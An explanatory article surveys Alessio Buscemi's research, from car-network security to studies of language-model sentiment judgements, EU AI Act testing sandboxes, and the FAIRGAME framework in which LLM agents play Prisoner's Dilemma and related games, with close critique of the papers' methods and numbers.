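# Alessio Buscemi's game-theoretic studies of language-model agents and AI governance

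## Who is Alessio Buscemi, and what led to the game experiments?

Alessio Buscemi is a computer engineer at the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST), a public research institute, who tests how large language models behave. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in a text, called the prompt, and produce a reply. In much of Buscemi's research since 2025, nearly all of it joint work, language models play simple games against each other. Every combination of choices in such a game has a known penalty or reward, so a researcher can compare what a model does with what a purely self-interested player would do. Buscemi and several co-authors wrote FAIRGAME, the open-source software that runs these games, and a collaboration with The Anh Han's group at Teesside University in England applied the approach to AI regulation.

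### From car networks to chatbots

Buscemi took a master's degree at Roma Tre University in 2018 and began a doctorate in Luxembourg in January 2019 on the security of the networks inside cars. In most cars, the control units for steering, brakes and so on exchange messages over a shared line called the CAN bus. According to a University of Luxembourg profile, the CAN bus was designed without encryption or any way to check who sent a message, so an attacker who plugs a device into the car can send forged data. The line has too little bandwidth for cryptographic checks. Buscemi's project was to train a classifier to recognise each genuine control unit by its physical characteristics and so detect intruders.

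Buscemi then worked on a postdoctoral project on car security with Honda's research arm, according to a 2025 speaker biography from Open & Agile Smart Cities, a network of cities. He also worked as a software engineer at Lifeware, on a platform for a life insurer, before joining LIST.

Buscemi wrote his first papers on language models in 2024 with Daniele Proverbio of the University of Trento. *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs LLaMA on Multilingual Sentiment Analysis* reports a test of how well chatbots judge a writer's mood from a text. Buscemi and Proverbio made up 20 short texts with mixed or ironic feelings, such as one about a restaurant where the food was good but the waiter shot someone. They machine-translated the texts into ten languages, and native speakers checked the translations. ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Gemini Pro and the smallest version of LLaMA2 then rated the writer's mood from 1 (absolutely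 unhappy) to 10 (absolutely happy). Each model rated each text several times because its answers vary from run to run. For comparison, 62 volunteers rated the texts in their native languages.

The two ChatGPT versions gave average ratings from 3 to 9, close to the volunteers' on most texts. Gemini Pro followed the same pattern, but its ratings were slightly more negative. LLaMA2's averages stayed almost entirely between 7 and 8.5. It gave 7.8 to an ironic text about a restaurant, whose writer resolves never again to listen to the friend who recommended it. Both ChatGPT versions and LLaMA2 also missed the irony in a text praising the idea of visiting Thailand in the monsoon season, while Gemini's rating matched the human one.

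Buscemi and Proverbio isolated the effect of language by dividing each rating by the model's average for the same text across all ten languages, then averaging the results over the 20 texts. A score above 1 means the model rated the same material as more cheerful in that language than on average. ChatGPT 3.5 scored high in German, Polish and Russian and low in French, Italian and Japanese. ChatGPT 4 scored above average in Chinese and slightly below average in Polish. Gemini's scores varied the most, with German and Chinese far above average and Polish and Russian far below. Its safety filter, left at Google's default setting, was also inconsistent. For a sarcastic text about eating where the local bullies hang out, the filter blocked all ten Japanese runs and none of the Chinese ones.

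It is hard to say how much of this is bias. The 62 volunteers were spread over ten languages, about six per language, and their ratings differed between languages at least as much as the models' did. The translations were also not quite equivalent. A waiter shoots someone in the English text but kills the victim in the German and Portuguese ones, and a jaywalker in the English text uses a pedestrian crossing in the Italian one. A model that rated those versions differently might have been responding correctly to the differences. The filter's inconsistency is a firmer finding because it doesn't depend on human ratings. The same text in the same language was often blocked on one run and not on the next.

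The lack of a yardstick was a more direct problem in Buscemi's second study with Proverbio, *Large Language Models' Detection of Political Orientation in Newspapers* (2024). The two researchers collected 1,000 articles from 40 newspapers in 27 countries over five days in May 2024. ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, Gemini Pro and Gemini Pro 1.5 placed each article on two scales from −10 to 10, one from the economic left to the right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. ChatGPT 4 gave the vast majority of articles zero on both scales. Gemini Pro put 35% of them in the far corner of the libertarian left, whereas its successor, Gemini Pro 1.5, produced a cluster on the authoritarian right.

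No human experts rated the articles, so the study shows that the models disagreed but not which of them was closest to the truth. The scraper also selected articles by the length of the link and of the text, regardless of subject. Some may have had no political content, in which case ChatGPT 4's zeros were reasonable. Both papers tested models released between 2022 and 2024, which their developers have long since replaced.

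### Testing AI systems for regulators

Buscemi is an AI engineer and has managed LIST's Technical Sandbox since 2024, according to the biography from Open & Agile Smart Cities. The sandbox is a facility for checking AI systems for fairness, factual accuracy, robustness, explainability and security. Buscemi was still at LIST in October 2026, the date of *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, a paper by Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues that presents open-source software for running such checks.

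The work on languages continued there with a larger team and newer models. In *Mind the Language Gap*, Buscemi, Lothritz and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3 405B and a Gemini 1.5 model for social prejudice in English, Spanish, French, German, Catalan and Luxembourgish. The prompts covered seven subjects, including racism, sexism and religion, and each came with an answer that an unprejudiced model should give. GPT-4o and Claude did best, passing around 75% of the tests. On average, the models did best in English and worst in Luxembourgish.

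That fits the idea that models behave worse in languages for which they had little training text, but poor translation could also explain it. GPT-4o had translated the prompts from English, and the team had checked machine translations against human ones only among English, Spanish and Catalan. A badly translated Luxembourgish prompt could therefore have made a model seem prejudiced. Buscemi and colleagues also point out that GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it was answering prompts it had worded itself.

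Much of the testing at LIST has a legal purpose. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses job applicants. These duties are broad. For example, a system must be robust, but nobody has agreed on a threshold for many such properties. In *MARLA*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) describe the result as a gap between engineers and lawyers. Engineers answer a question about robustness with a benchmark score, while lawyers think of obligations, and neither group can easily tell whether the other's answer is sufficient.

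In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) try to close the gap with a checklist that sorts the law's demands into eleven requirements. Seven follow the principles of an EU expert group on trustworthy AI, and the other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping. They split each requirement into smaller ones and attach methods of verification. Each method is either a control, which checks procedures and safeguards, or a test, which is an experiment on how the system behaves. It is applied to the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. The methods for robustness include stress testing and deliberate attacks, while all seven for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time. They intend the mapping as a reusable starting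 point and leave room for other readings of the law.

*The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026), by Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, is about what regulators might learn from such checks. It distinguishes two kinds of sandbox that people often confuse. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised arrangement in which a public authority guides a company while it develops or tests an AI system. Every EU member state must have at least one by August 2027. A technical sandbox is the testing environment where engineers measure properties such as accuracy, robustness and bias, with or without a regulator present.

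The "bathtub" is a diagram by the sociologist James Coleman, in which pressure runs down from society to individuals and the effects of their actions run back up. In the paper's version, the European Commission is at the top and the companies that build or use AI systems are at the bottom. Lawmakers write a duty in general terms, and a company finds out what that duty means for a particular system only when it has to choose and run a test. One company's result is too little evidence to change a rule. National authorities, standards bodies and the EU's AI Office have to pool many results, which they can do only if the results come in a comparable form. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues conclude that technical sandboxes with a common, machine-readable format are the foundation of regulatory learning. As a further reason, they note that software changes quickly, while the Act allows up to four years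 between some of its reviews.

This model describes how learning could happen, but there is little evidence that it does. The *MARLA* paper cites Allen's 2025 review of ten years of sandboxes in finance, which found little sign that benefits to the participating firms had improved regulation more widely. Buscemi's group has one pilot as evidence, in which LIST tested an Italian startup's language-model assistant for drafting data-protection assessments. Buscemi and colleagues report that a standard set of attack prompts exposed a weakness in the assistant, and that the work contributed to the pilot's official exit report. An EU-funded consortium stood in for the public authority, and the tests ran outside the new software's own testing engine. It is not yet known whether any regulator will change a rule because of such reports.

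### Players, payoffs and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the sentiment, newspaper and bias studies, a model answers a prompt alone, and its answer doesn't affect anyone else's next move. These studies therefore can't show what a model does when its result depends on another model's choice, or when the other model can retaliate. It was also repeatedly unclear what the right answer was. A game helps with both problems because it has two or more players and the designer fixes the consequences in advance.

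Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations. A game has players, each of whom chooses an action, and it assigns each player a payoff for every combination of actions. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects in separate cells must each decide whether to keep silent or to betray the other. Keeping silent counts as cooperating and betrayal as defecting. Buscemi's later experiments state the payoffs as penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, so lower is better:

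| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 10, B gets 0 |
| A defects | A gets 0, B gets 10 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

Lower numbers are better in this game. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 10 by cooperating and 6 by defecting. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is A's best choice whatever B does. B faces the same numbers, so two self-interested players both defect and get 6 each. This outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing their choice alone, since a player who switched to cooperating would get 10. The dilemma is that both players would have done better by cooperating, which would have given them 2 each.

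Repetition can change the reasoning, because a player can punish a betrayal in later rounds. Suppose that both players cooperate until someone defects, and from then on always defect. A player who betrays now gets a penalty of 0 instead of 2 this round, which saves 2, but a penalty of 6 instead of 2 in every later round, which loses 4 each time. If the game continues after each round with probability *p*, the player can expect *p*/(1 − *p*) further rounds, so betraying is worthwhile only when 2 is greater than 4*p*/(1 − *p*), or when *p* is below one third. When *p* is higher, two selfish players can keep cooperating.

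This no longer works when the players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a betrayal in round ten of ten, so both players defect there. Cooperating in round nine then can't secure cooperation in round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Strictly self-interested players who know the length of the game, and expect each other to reason this way, end with a total penalty of 60 each, compared with 20 each if they had cooperated in all ten rounds. It therefore matters a good deal what an experimenter tells the players about when the game will end.

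In these experiments, an LLM agent is a large language model prompted to act as one of the players. A program gives the model the rules and penalties, asks for a choice, and works out the result from the reply. In a repeated game, the program also adds the record of earlier rounds to the next prompt. The model itself does not change between rounds, so any apparent revenge or forgiveness has to come from that record. The penalties are only numbers in the prompt, and a model may or may not make choices that keep them low. Translating the prompt into another language does not change the game in game-theoretic terms, but the 2024 studies gave good reason to doubt that the models' choices would stay the same.

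## How does FAIRGAME work, and what did its first experiments find?

FAIRGAME (Framework for AI Agents Bias Recognition using Game Theory) runs the same game many times while changing one thing about the players, such as the model behind them or the language of the prompt. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *FAIRGAME*. "Bias" here means a change in play that comes from the model, the language or the persona while the payoffs stay the same, not the social prejudice that LIST tests for. A persona is a line in the prompt that gives an agent a character, such as "selfish".

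For example, if two copies of a model cooperate in English but betray each other in Vietnamese under identical penalties, that counts as a bias. The term "bias" fits differences between languages better than differences between personas, because an agent that defects after the prompt has described it as selfish may be following instructions.

### One run, step by step

A researcher starts by writing two kinds of file. The configuration file specifies the model, the languages, the maximum number of rounds, whether the agents know that number, their names and personas, and the payoff for every combination of choices. It can also specify an outcome that ends the game early, or let the agents exchange messages before they choose.

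The other file is the prompt template, which describes the game to the agent in ordinary language, with gaps for the details. Each language has its own template. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), a later study that uses the same software, the gaps are for the names, the persona, the payoff values, the round number and the record of earlier rounds. The program deletes optional passages when the configuration switches them off, so an agent without a persona gets a prompt that doesn't mention personas.

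Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, describe the separation of these two files as central to the design. One file holds the numbers and the other the wording, so a researcher can use the same penalties in French and Chinese prompts without retyping them.

FAIRGAME first checks that the files are complete and consistent with each other, then creates the games. The researcher can specify pairs of agents or have the program generate every combination of the listed personas. If the personas are cooperative and selfish, the program generates a cooperative pair, a selfish pair and a mixed pair.

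Each game then runs round by round. Suppose a selfish agent1 plays a cooperative agent2 in French. For each agent, the program fills in the French template with the penalties, persona and round number, and sends it to the model. The model replies in text, and the program extracts one of the two permitted choices. If agent1 defects and agent2 cooperates, the program looks up the penalties for that combination, 0 for agent1 and 10 for agent2. It then adds the choices and penalties to the history, which is included in both agents' next prompts. The game ends after the last round or when a stopping condition is met, and the program saves a log of every choice and payoff.

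The published pseudocode updates the history after each agent's turn, which would let agent2 see agent1's current move. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player must choose without knowing the other's move. The update order is probably a simplification, because the program can't calculate a penalty until both agents have chosen, and Huynh and colleagues describe prompts that contain only the previous rounds.

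### The first experiments

In early 2025, Buscemi and colleagues reported results from the first experiments for Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced all four models. In each game, both agents ran on the same model. They played in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese or Mandarin Chinese, and native speakers corrected the machine translations of the prompts.

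The agents were named "agent1" and "agent2", and their choices were called Option A and Option B. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A meant defecting and B meant cooperating. These neutral labels keep words like "betray" from influencing the model, but a model that tends to pick the first option on a list would look selfish. The paper describes no runs with the labels swapped.

Every game lasted ten rounds, but the agents knew this in only half of the conditions. They couldn't send messages and didn't know each other's personas.

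The team counted 72,000 decisions. This comes from 18 games, each repeated 10 times with 4 models in 5 languages, with 10 rounds per game and 2 decisions per round:

18 × 10 × 4 × 5 × 10 × 2 = 72,000

The 18 games correspond to the combinations of three versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, three persona pairings, and whether or not the agents knew the number of rounds. The total therefore seems to leave out the second game, the Battle of the Sexes. That game had only one version, so it would add 6 conditions and 24,000 decisions.

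The total of 72,000 decisions also makes the experiment look larger than it is. The decisions come from 3,600 games, and those within a game depend on each other because each agent reacts to earlier moves. Each combination of model, language, penalties, personas and knowledge of the game's length was played only ten times.

### Three versions of the dilemma

Buscemi and colleagues varied the penalties to find out whether the models respond to incentives. In all three versions, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 0 and the betrayed cooperator gets 10. The other penalties differ:

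| Version | Both cooperate | Both defect | Saved by betraying a cooperator | Lost per round if both then defect | Chance of another round needed for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2 each | 6 each | 2 | 4 | 1/3 |
| Harsh | 5 each | 8 each | 5 | 3 | 5/8 |
| Mild | 2 each | 8 each | 2 | 6 | 1/4 |

The versions are named for the strength of the dilemma, not the size of the penalties. Mutual defection carries a larger penalty in the mild version than in the conventional one, so players have a stronger reason to avoid it.

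The last column applies the rule of cooperating until the first betrayal and defecting from then on. If a player who betrays gains *g* now but loses *L* in every later round, cooperation is worthwhile when the chance of another round is at least *g*/(*g* + *L*). In the harsh version, that is 5/(5 + 3), or 62.5%. A player who thinks ahead but doesn't know when the game will end should therefore cooperate least in the harsh version and most in the mild one, but one who knows which round is last and reasons backwards from it should defect in all three.

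The harsh version also fails a condition that a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma normally has to satisfy, which is that steady cooperation is better than taking turns at betraying each other. In the conventional and mild versions, each player's total penalty over two rounds is 2 + 2 = 4 for cooperating and 0 + 10 = 10 for taking turns. In the harsh version, cooperating gives 5 + 5 = 10, the same as taking turns. A pair of agents could defect half the time and do no worse than a pair that always cooperated, so the average defection rate can't show whether agents in the harsh version were failing to cooperate or had settled into harmless turn-taking.

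### How the agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma

In most conditions the results leaned towards mutual defection, as standard theory predicts for self-interested players. Buscemi and colleagues also found that, averaged over each model's games, the agents defected most in the harsh version and least in the mild one, as expected, so the models were at least partly responding to the numbers in the prompt. Mistral Large and GPT-4o reacted more strongly to the penalties than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

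Personas had a large effect. Two selfish agents consistently defected against each other, so their penalties were high and varied little between runs. In mixed pairs, the selfish agent exploited the cooperative one, which received the higher penalty. This is unsurprising if the models were acting out the characters in their prompts. But it shows that a single line of description can influence an agent's choices more than the penalties do, since both agents faced the same possible penalties.

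Language also affected the results, though the pattern is less clear. Penalties were generally lower in English, particularly for GPT-4o and Claude, meaning the agents cooperated more. Penalties were high in Chinese and Vietnamese, especially for Mistral Large, and varied widely in French and Arabic. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models may have had trouble interpreting the game in some languages, or that cultural differences in the training text may have contributed.

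The experiment can't distinguish these explanations from a difference in the prompts. Native speakers edited the translations, which is more reliable than machine translation alone, but mistakes can remain. For instance, if a translated prompt made the penalties read like rewards, a model that followed it literally would play a different game.

The four models also behaved differently over the ten rounds. Claude and Llama defected less as the game went on, which would fit answering cooperation with cooperation. Mistral's play was stable in the conventional and harsh versions but became more cooperative in the mild one. GPT-4o became more cooperative in the harsh version and more selfish in the other two, for no obvious strategic reason. These are averages over languages and personas, so a slow decline in defection could come from many pairs changing gradually or from a few pairs switching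 completely.

### Why did a known ending increase cooperation?

Agents that knew there would be ten rounds cooperated more than agents that did not. The effect was largest for Claude and GPT-4o, especially in English, and smaller for Mistral. It appeared in cooperative and mixed pairs, but selfish pairs kept defecting either way.

Backward induction predicts the opposite. Self-interested players who know which round is last can reason back from it to the first, which leads them to defect in every round. Players who don't know which round is last can't reason this way, so fear of retaliation remains a reason for them to cooperate.

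Buscemi and colleagues suggest that agents who know the game's length can plan with the end in mind, while uncertainty discourages cooperation. For self-interested players, though, planning with the end in mind leads to defection. Another possible explanation is that mentioning ten rounds cues the model to treat the game as repeated, and people who write about repeated dilemmas often recommend cooperation. The experiment didn't test this, but a future one could by telling some agents that the game has several rounds without saying how many.

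The paper also labels this comparison inconsistently. In the described set-up, agents never knew their opponent's persona, and the two conditions differed in whether they knew the number of rounds. Yet the captions of the main charts for both games, and parts of the discussion, refer to "knowledge of opponent's personality". These labels are probably left over from an earlier design, since the count of 18 games doesn't allow for a further condition and the formula for one of the paper's scores refers to knowledge of the rounds. But if the captions were right, the charts would show the effect of knowing the opponent's personality, not evidence about backward induction. The experiment needs to be repeated with clear labels before anyone relies on the finding.

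The paper is inconsistent about the models too. Its results refer to GPT-4o, but its table of model settings lists GPT-4, an older model, even in the latest revision. In at least one version, the table also has a Gemini 1.5 model in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anyone reproducing the GPT-4o results would have to check the configuration files to find out which model produced them.

### The Battle of the Sexes

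The second game tests coordination. Both players want to make the same choice, but they disagree on which. Here the numbers are rewards, so higher is better. If both choose Option A, the first player gets 10 and the second gets 7. If both choose Option B, the first gets 7 and the second gets 10. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, since a player who switched alone would fall from 7 or 10 to 0. The theory doesn't determine which of the two the players should reach. Over ten rounds, they could share the benefit fairly by alternating between A and B, for an average of 8.5 each per round. If each player insisted on their own favourite, both would get 0 every time. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses at random, picking their favourite with probability 10/17. They then match in only about 48% of rounds and average about 4.1 each per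 round.

The agents generally tried to coordinate and became better at it over the ten rounds. Claude's agents matched fairly often from the start and almost always by the end. GPT-4o's agents mostly mismatched at first but reached moderate coordination. Mistral's agents still mismatched fairly often at the end, and Llama's remained largely uncoordinated. All four models cooperated most when prompted in French, whereas English had produced the most cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a single ranking of languages from cooperative to selfish wouldn't fit both games.

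Selfish personas sharply reduced coordination and led to low rewards, even though a self-interested player in this game does better by coordinating. A player who expects the other to insist on Option B should also choose B, which earns 7 rather than 0. Holding out for a few rounds can make sense as a bargaining tactic, but an agent that keeps doing so lowers its own reward. The models may have treated "selfish" as a description of a stubborn character rather than as an instruction to maximise their own reward. This difference would not show up in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where stubbornness and self-interest both lead to defection.

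### Four scores for comparing models

Buscemi and colleagues summarise each model's behaviour in four scores. In these calculations, *y* stands for the results of a model's games:

| Score | What it measures | Calculation before scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Internal variability | How much outcomes differ between runs | Variance of all of *y* |
| Cross-language inconsistency | How much outcomes differ between languages | Average *y* over the rounds, take the variance across languages, then average over personas and knowledge of the length |
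| Sensitivity to payoff | How much play changes with the penalties | Average gap, round by round, between the harsh and mild versions |
| Variability over rounds | How much play changes during a game | Variance across rounds, averaged over the versions of the game |

They then divide each score by the highest score among the tested models, so the most variable model always scores 1, and a model with half as much variation scores 0.5. Because the scores are relative, one model would score 1 even if all four were almost perfectly consistent, and adding a very erratic fifth model would lower the other scores. The scores can therefore rank these four models, but they can't be compared with scores from another set of models.

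In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Mistral had the highest internal variability and varied most over the rounds, while GPT-4o was the most sensitive to the penalties. Llama was the most stable overall. In the Battle of the Sexes, Mistral was the least consistent across languages and Claude varied most over the rounds. The team left out payoff sensitivity for that game because the game had only one set of rewards.

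Buscemi and colleagues define the first score, internal variability, as the variation between repeats of the same scenario, but the formula takes the variance of the whole set of results, which includes different languages and personas. A model that always cooperated when given a "cooperative" persona and always defected when given a "selfish" one would therefore get a high score, even if it behaved identically in every repeat. This might help to explain Mistral's result. Its temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers, was only 0.3, compared with 0.9 for Llama and 1.0 for the OpenAI model, so one would expect its repeats to differ less.

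Buscemi and colleagues treat higher scores as worse. This is reasonable for inconsistency between languages but harder to justify for the other scores, because a good player may need to respond to a change in the penalties or to the opponent's previous move. In the Battle of the Sexes, Claude had high variability over rounds and coordinated nearly perfectly at the end, while Llama was more consistent and mostly failed to coordinate. A company choosing a model for negotiations would want to know how well it did as well as how steady it was.

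### Did the models recognise the game?

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model's choices might reflect what it learned from them about the game rather than a general inclination to cooperate. Buscemi and colleagues first asked the models about classic games. The models correctly described the rules, the best strategies and the usual discussions of selfishness and cooperation.

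The team then disguised the dilemma as a story about plane crash survivors on an uninhabited island who had to decide whether to hunt together. The prompt replaced the numerical penalties with descriptions, such as starvation for failing to cooperate. The agents still cooperated at a high rate. However, the models identified the story as a Prisoner's Dilemma when asked directly, so the researchers could not tell whether the agents cooperated because of what they had learned about the game or because they were inclined to.

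Even a model that hadn't recognised the story might have cooperated, because if refusing leads to starvation, cooperation may be the best choice for a selfish survivor too. In that case there is no dilemma. A correct answer to a direct question also doesn't prove that the model was thinking of the Prisoner's Dilemma while it played. A better test would keep the exact penalties but use an unfamiliar game whose best strategy isn't in any textbook.

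Buscemi and colleagues describe the cooperation in the plane-crash story as consistent with their main results, but they had earlier summarised those results as mostly favouring defection. The two statements may refer to different personas or versions of the game. It is hard to tell from them how cooperative the models were by default, and the experiments had no condition without a persona, which would have been the most direct way to find out.

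The team also gave the agents famous identities. An agent in the role of Adolf Hitler consistently betrayed its opponent, while one in the role of Mahatma Gandhi consistently cooperated. The penalties can't explain the difference, so the models must have drawn on what they had learned about the two men. This is stronger evidence than the plane-crash test that prior knowledge affects play, but the knowledge is about the characters, not the game.

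### Recognition and use with chatbots

The paper won one of three Outstanding Paper Awards at the 2025 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Bologna. According to ECAI 2025's *Paper Awards* (2025), the programme chairs made the final choice after considering the reviews, committee nominations and advice from outside experts. Teesside University's *FAIRGAME* (2026) reports thousands of submissions.

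LIST also offers a version of the software for testing chatbots before a company releases them. According to LIST's *FAIRGAME* page, the program simulates conversations between the chatbot and hundreds of AI-generated users, each with an identity, a personality, a goal and a request. At the end of a conversation, the chatbot and the simulated user each make a decision, and each decision earns the chatbot a reward or a penalty. For instance, a company might penalise its chatbot for approving a refund that the rules don't allow. The total measures how well the chatbot meets the company's expectations.

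This goes beyond a fixed list of test questions because the simulated user can respond to what the chatbot says. But the results depend on how realistic the simulated users are. In the first experiments, a one-word persona was enough to make agents defect consistently, and a simulated "angry customer" could be just as exaggerated. LIST's page includes no comparison with real customers.

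## Do language, messages and the size of payoffs change how models play?

In the first FAIRGAME experiments, two agents played without talking to each other, for penalties between 0 and 10. In later studies, Buscemi and several co-authors let the agents exchange messages, added a third player, and multiplied the penalties by up to 1,000. While studying penalties, they also found a fault in FAIRGAME's Arabic and Chinese prompts, which undermines part of the earlier evidence on language.

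### Messages between agents

In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) let each agent send one message per round before either chose a move. They ran the games in July 2025 with GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, and repeated every condition without messages. Half the games lasted one round and half lasted ten.

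The team played 4,320 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. For the Battle of the Sexes the paper prints 1,420 games, but the number should be 1,440. The paper also gives 15,840 decisions for that game, which matches 720 one-round games with 2 decisions each and 720 ten-round games with 20 each:

720 × 2 + 720 × 20 = 15,840

A message in these games is a promise that nobody enforces. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it should make no difference to self-interested players, because defecting is better whatever the other player has promised. In the Battle of the Sexes, it could help a good deal, because if one player announces Option A and the other believes it, the second player's best reply is also Option A.

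The results don't fit this well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, messages lowered Llama's penalties in Arabic and in most of the English games, with the larger drop in English. They raised Llama's penalties in Vietnamese, though these were still lower than in the other two languages. GPT-4o's penalties rose slightly in all three languages. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that communication fosters cooperation in this game, but that describes only two of the six combinations of model and language. They may have had the ten-round games in mind, where Llama's agents cooperated more steadily with messages than without.

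In the Battle of the Sexes, messages mostly hindered coordination. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o agents without messages went from almost complete mismatch to moderate coordination, while those with messages improved only slightly. Llama agents improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them. Perhaps each agent announced its preferred option and then stuck to it. The team measured the length of the messages and counted the most frequent words, but did not check whether agents did what they had announced. Results for this game varied widely, partly because it had a third as many runs.

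*When Numbers Start Talking* restricted some agents to messages made of numbers. The numbers were far from random, and agents often reused values from the payoff table, but their effect on cooperation differed between models.

### Three players and a shared pot

In December 2025, Huynh and colleagues, with Buscemi as a co-author, extended FAIRGAME to a public goods game. In each round, three players decide whether to put 10 units into a common pot or keep them. The program multiplies the pot by a factor *r* and divides it equally among all three, including anyone who contributed nothing:

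payoff = *r* × (total contributions) / 3 − own contribution

Suppose *r* is 2 and two players contribute while the third does not. The pot of 20 doubles to 40, so each player receives 13.33. The two contributors each gain a net 3.33, and the third player gains 13.33. If the third player had contributed too, all three would have gained 10. Contributing 10 returns only 6.67 to the contributor, so each player does better by keeping the money, whatever the others do. But if nobody contributes, everyone gains 0.

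GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played this game in English and Vietnamese for ten rounds, with *r* set to 1.1, 2 or 2.9. The agents knew the number of rounds. Contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 6.33 at the lowest setting and by 0.33 at the highest, so a strictly self-interested player would contribute nothing at any of the three settings. The agents contributed more as *r* rose. Typically, 40–60% contributed at first, and the rate then fell, more steeply in Vietnamese than in English.

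Agents with a selfish persona almost never contributed. GPT-4o's contribution rate was zero, Mistral's was about 1% and Claude's was about 2%. Huynh and colleagues interpret Claude's 2% as a prosocial tendency that survives the instruction to be selfish. A difference of one or two percentage points is weak evidence for this, especially as the Claude curves average eight runs and the GPT-4o curves six, not the planned ten.

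With cooperative personas, the gap between English and Vietnamese reached 29 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest gap, while Mistral contributed at nearly the same rate in both languages. The paper's conclusion that English produced substantially more cooperation "across all models" doesn't hold for Mistral.

### Which strategy is an agent following?

Two agents can cooperate equally often for different reasons. One might always cooperate with a probability of one half, for instance, while another retaliates after every betrayal. Huynh and colleagues tried to identify the rule behind the choices by comparing Prisoner's Dilemma games with four standard strategies:

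| Strategy | Rule |
|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | Cooperate in every round |
| Always Defect | Defect in every round |
| Tit-for-Tat | Cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | Cooperate first, then repeat your own last move if the other player cooperated and switch if they defected |

They trained a neural network on simulated games between players who followed these rules, some with a 5% chance of a slip on each move. The network identified the right strategy in about 94% of cases with slips. They then used it to classify games played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large and GPT-4o, and kept only the cases in which it was more than 90% confident.

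Win-Stay-Lose-Shift was the most common label for Llama (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%). The most common label was Always Cooperate for Claude (31.7%) and Tit-for-Tat for Mistral (29.9%). Always Defect accounted for 10.2% of GPT-4o's labels and 19.7% of Mistral's.

Ten rounds are often too few to support such labels. If both agents cooperate throughout, their moves fit Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift equally well, because the three rules differ only in how a player responds once someone has defected. Even a classifier that is accurate on simulated games can't tell them apart from those moves. Huynh and colleagues gave each game every label that fits, so one fully cooperative game can count towards all three strategies. They acknowledge that ten rounds may be too short, and cite research suggesting that human players are mostly still learning in games of under 25 rounds.

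The paper also contradicts itself about language. In the main text, Arabic prompts produced the most Always Defect, followed by Vietnamese, but in the appendix English produced the most, and Vietnamese produced the most Always Cooperate. Both passages give cultural explanations, such as individualism in English texts or community norms in Vietnamese ones, but someone would need to establish which ranking is correct before trying to explain it. The paper is also inconsistent about Llama, which mainly plays Win-Stay-Lose-Shift in the results but is described in the conclusion as frequently defecting throughout.

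### Why multiplying the payoffs should change nothing

In the same study, Huynh and colleagues ran a small test of payoff size by multiplying all the penalties in the Prisoner's Dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10. As the penalties shrank, GPT-4o became more selfish and Mistral became less selfish.

In theory, multiplying every penalty by the same positive number should not have changed how the models played, because it only changes the units. If the penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 become 0, 20, 60 and 100, betraying a cooperator saves 20 instead of 2, but each later round of mutual defection adds 40 more than mutual cooperation would, instead of 4 more. Cooperation still becomes worthwhile when the chance of another round reaches 20/(20 + 40), or one third. Defecting is still the dominant strategy in a single round, and players who reason backwards from a known last round still defect throughout.

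Rescaling the penalties makes for an unusually clean experiment because game theory predicts that it won't change how a model plays at all, whereas it is debatable whether a model should play differently in French.

The prediction assumes that the agent cares only about the penalties and that the way the numbers are written doesn't affect its choices, as *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose an agent also dislikes betraying people as much as it dislikes 3 penalty points. It would refuse to betray a cooperator to save 2 points but would do so to save 20, and both choices would be rational. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation and gives each agent a persona. These details stay the same when the penalties are scaled, so a change in play doesn't by itself prove that a model reasons badly.

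### Ten sizes of penalty

Han and colleagues, again with Buscemi as a co-author, ran a much larger version of the test. The journal *Interface Focus* has accepted the paper. They used Grok 4.20, Qwen3 235B, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, each playing against a copy of itself. They multiplied the penalties by ten different factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and used FAIRGAME's five original languages. There were four persona pairings, because a mixed pair counts separately depending on which agent is selfish, and ten repeats of each combination:

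5 models × 10 scales × 5 languages × 4 pairings × 10 repeats = 10,000 games

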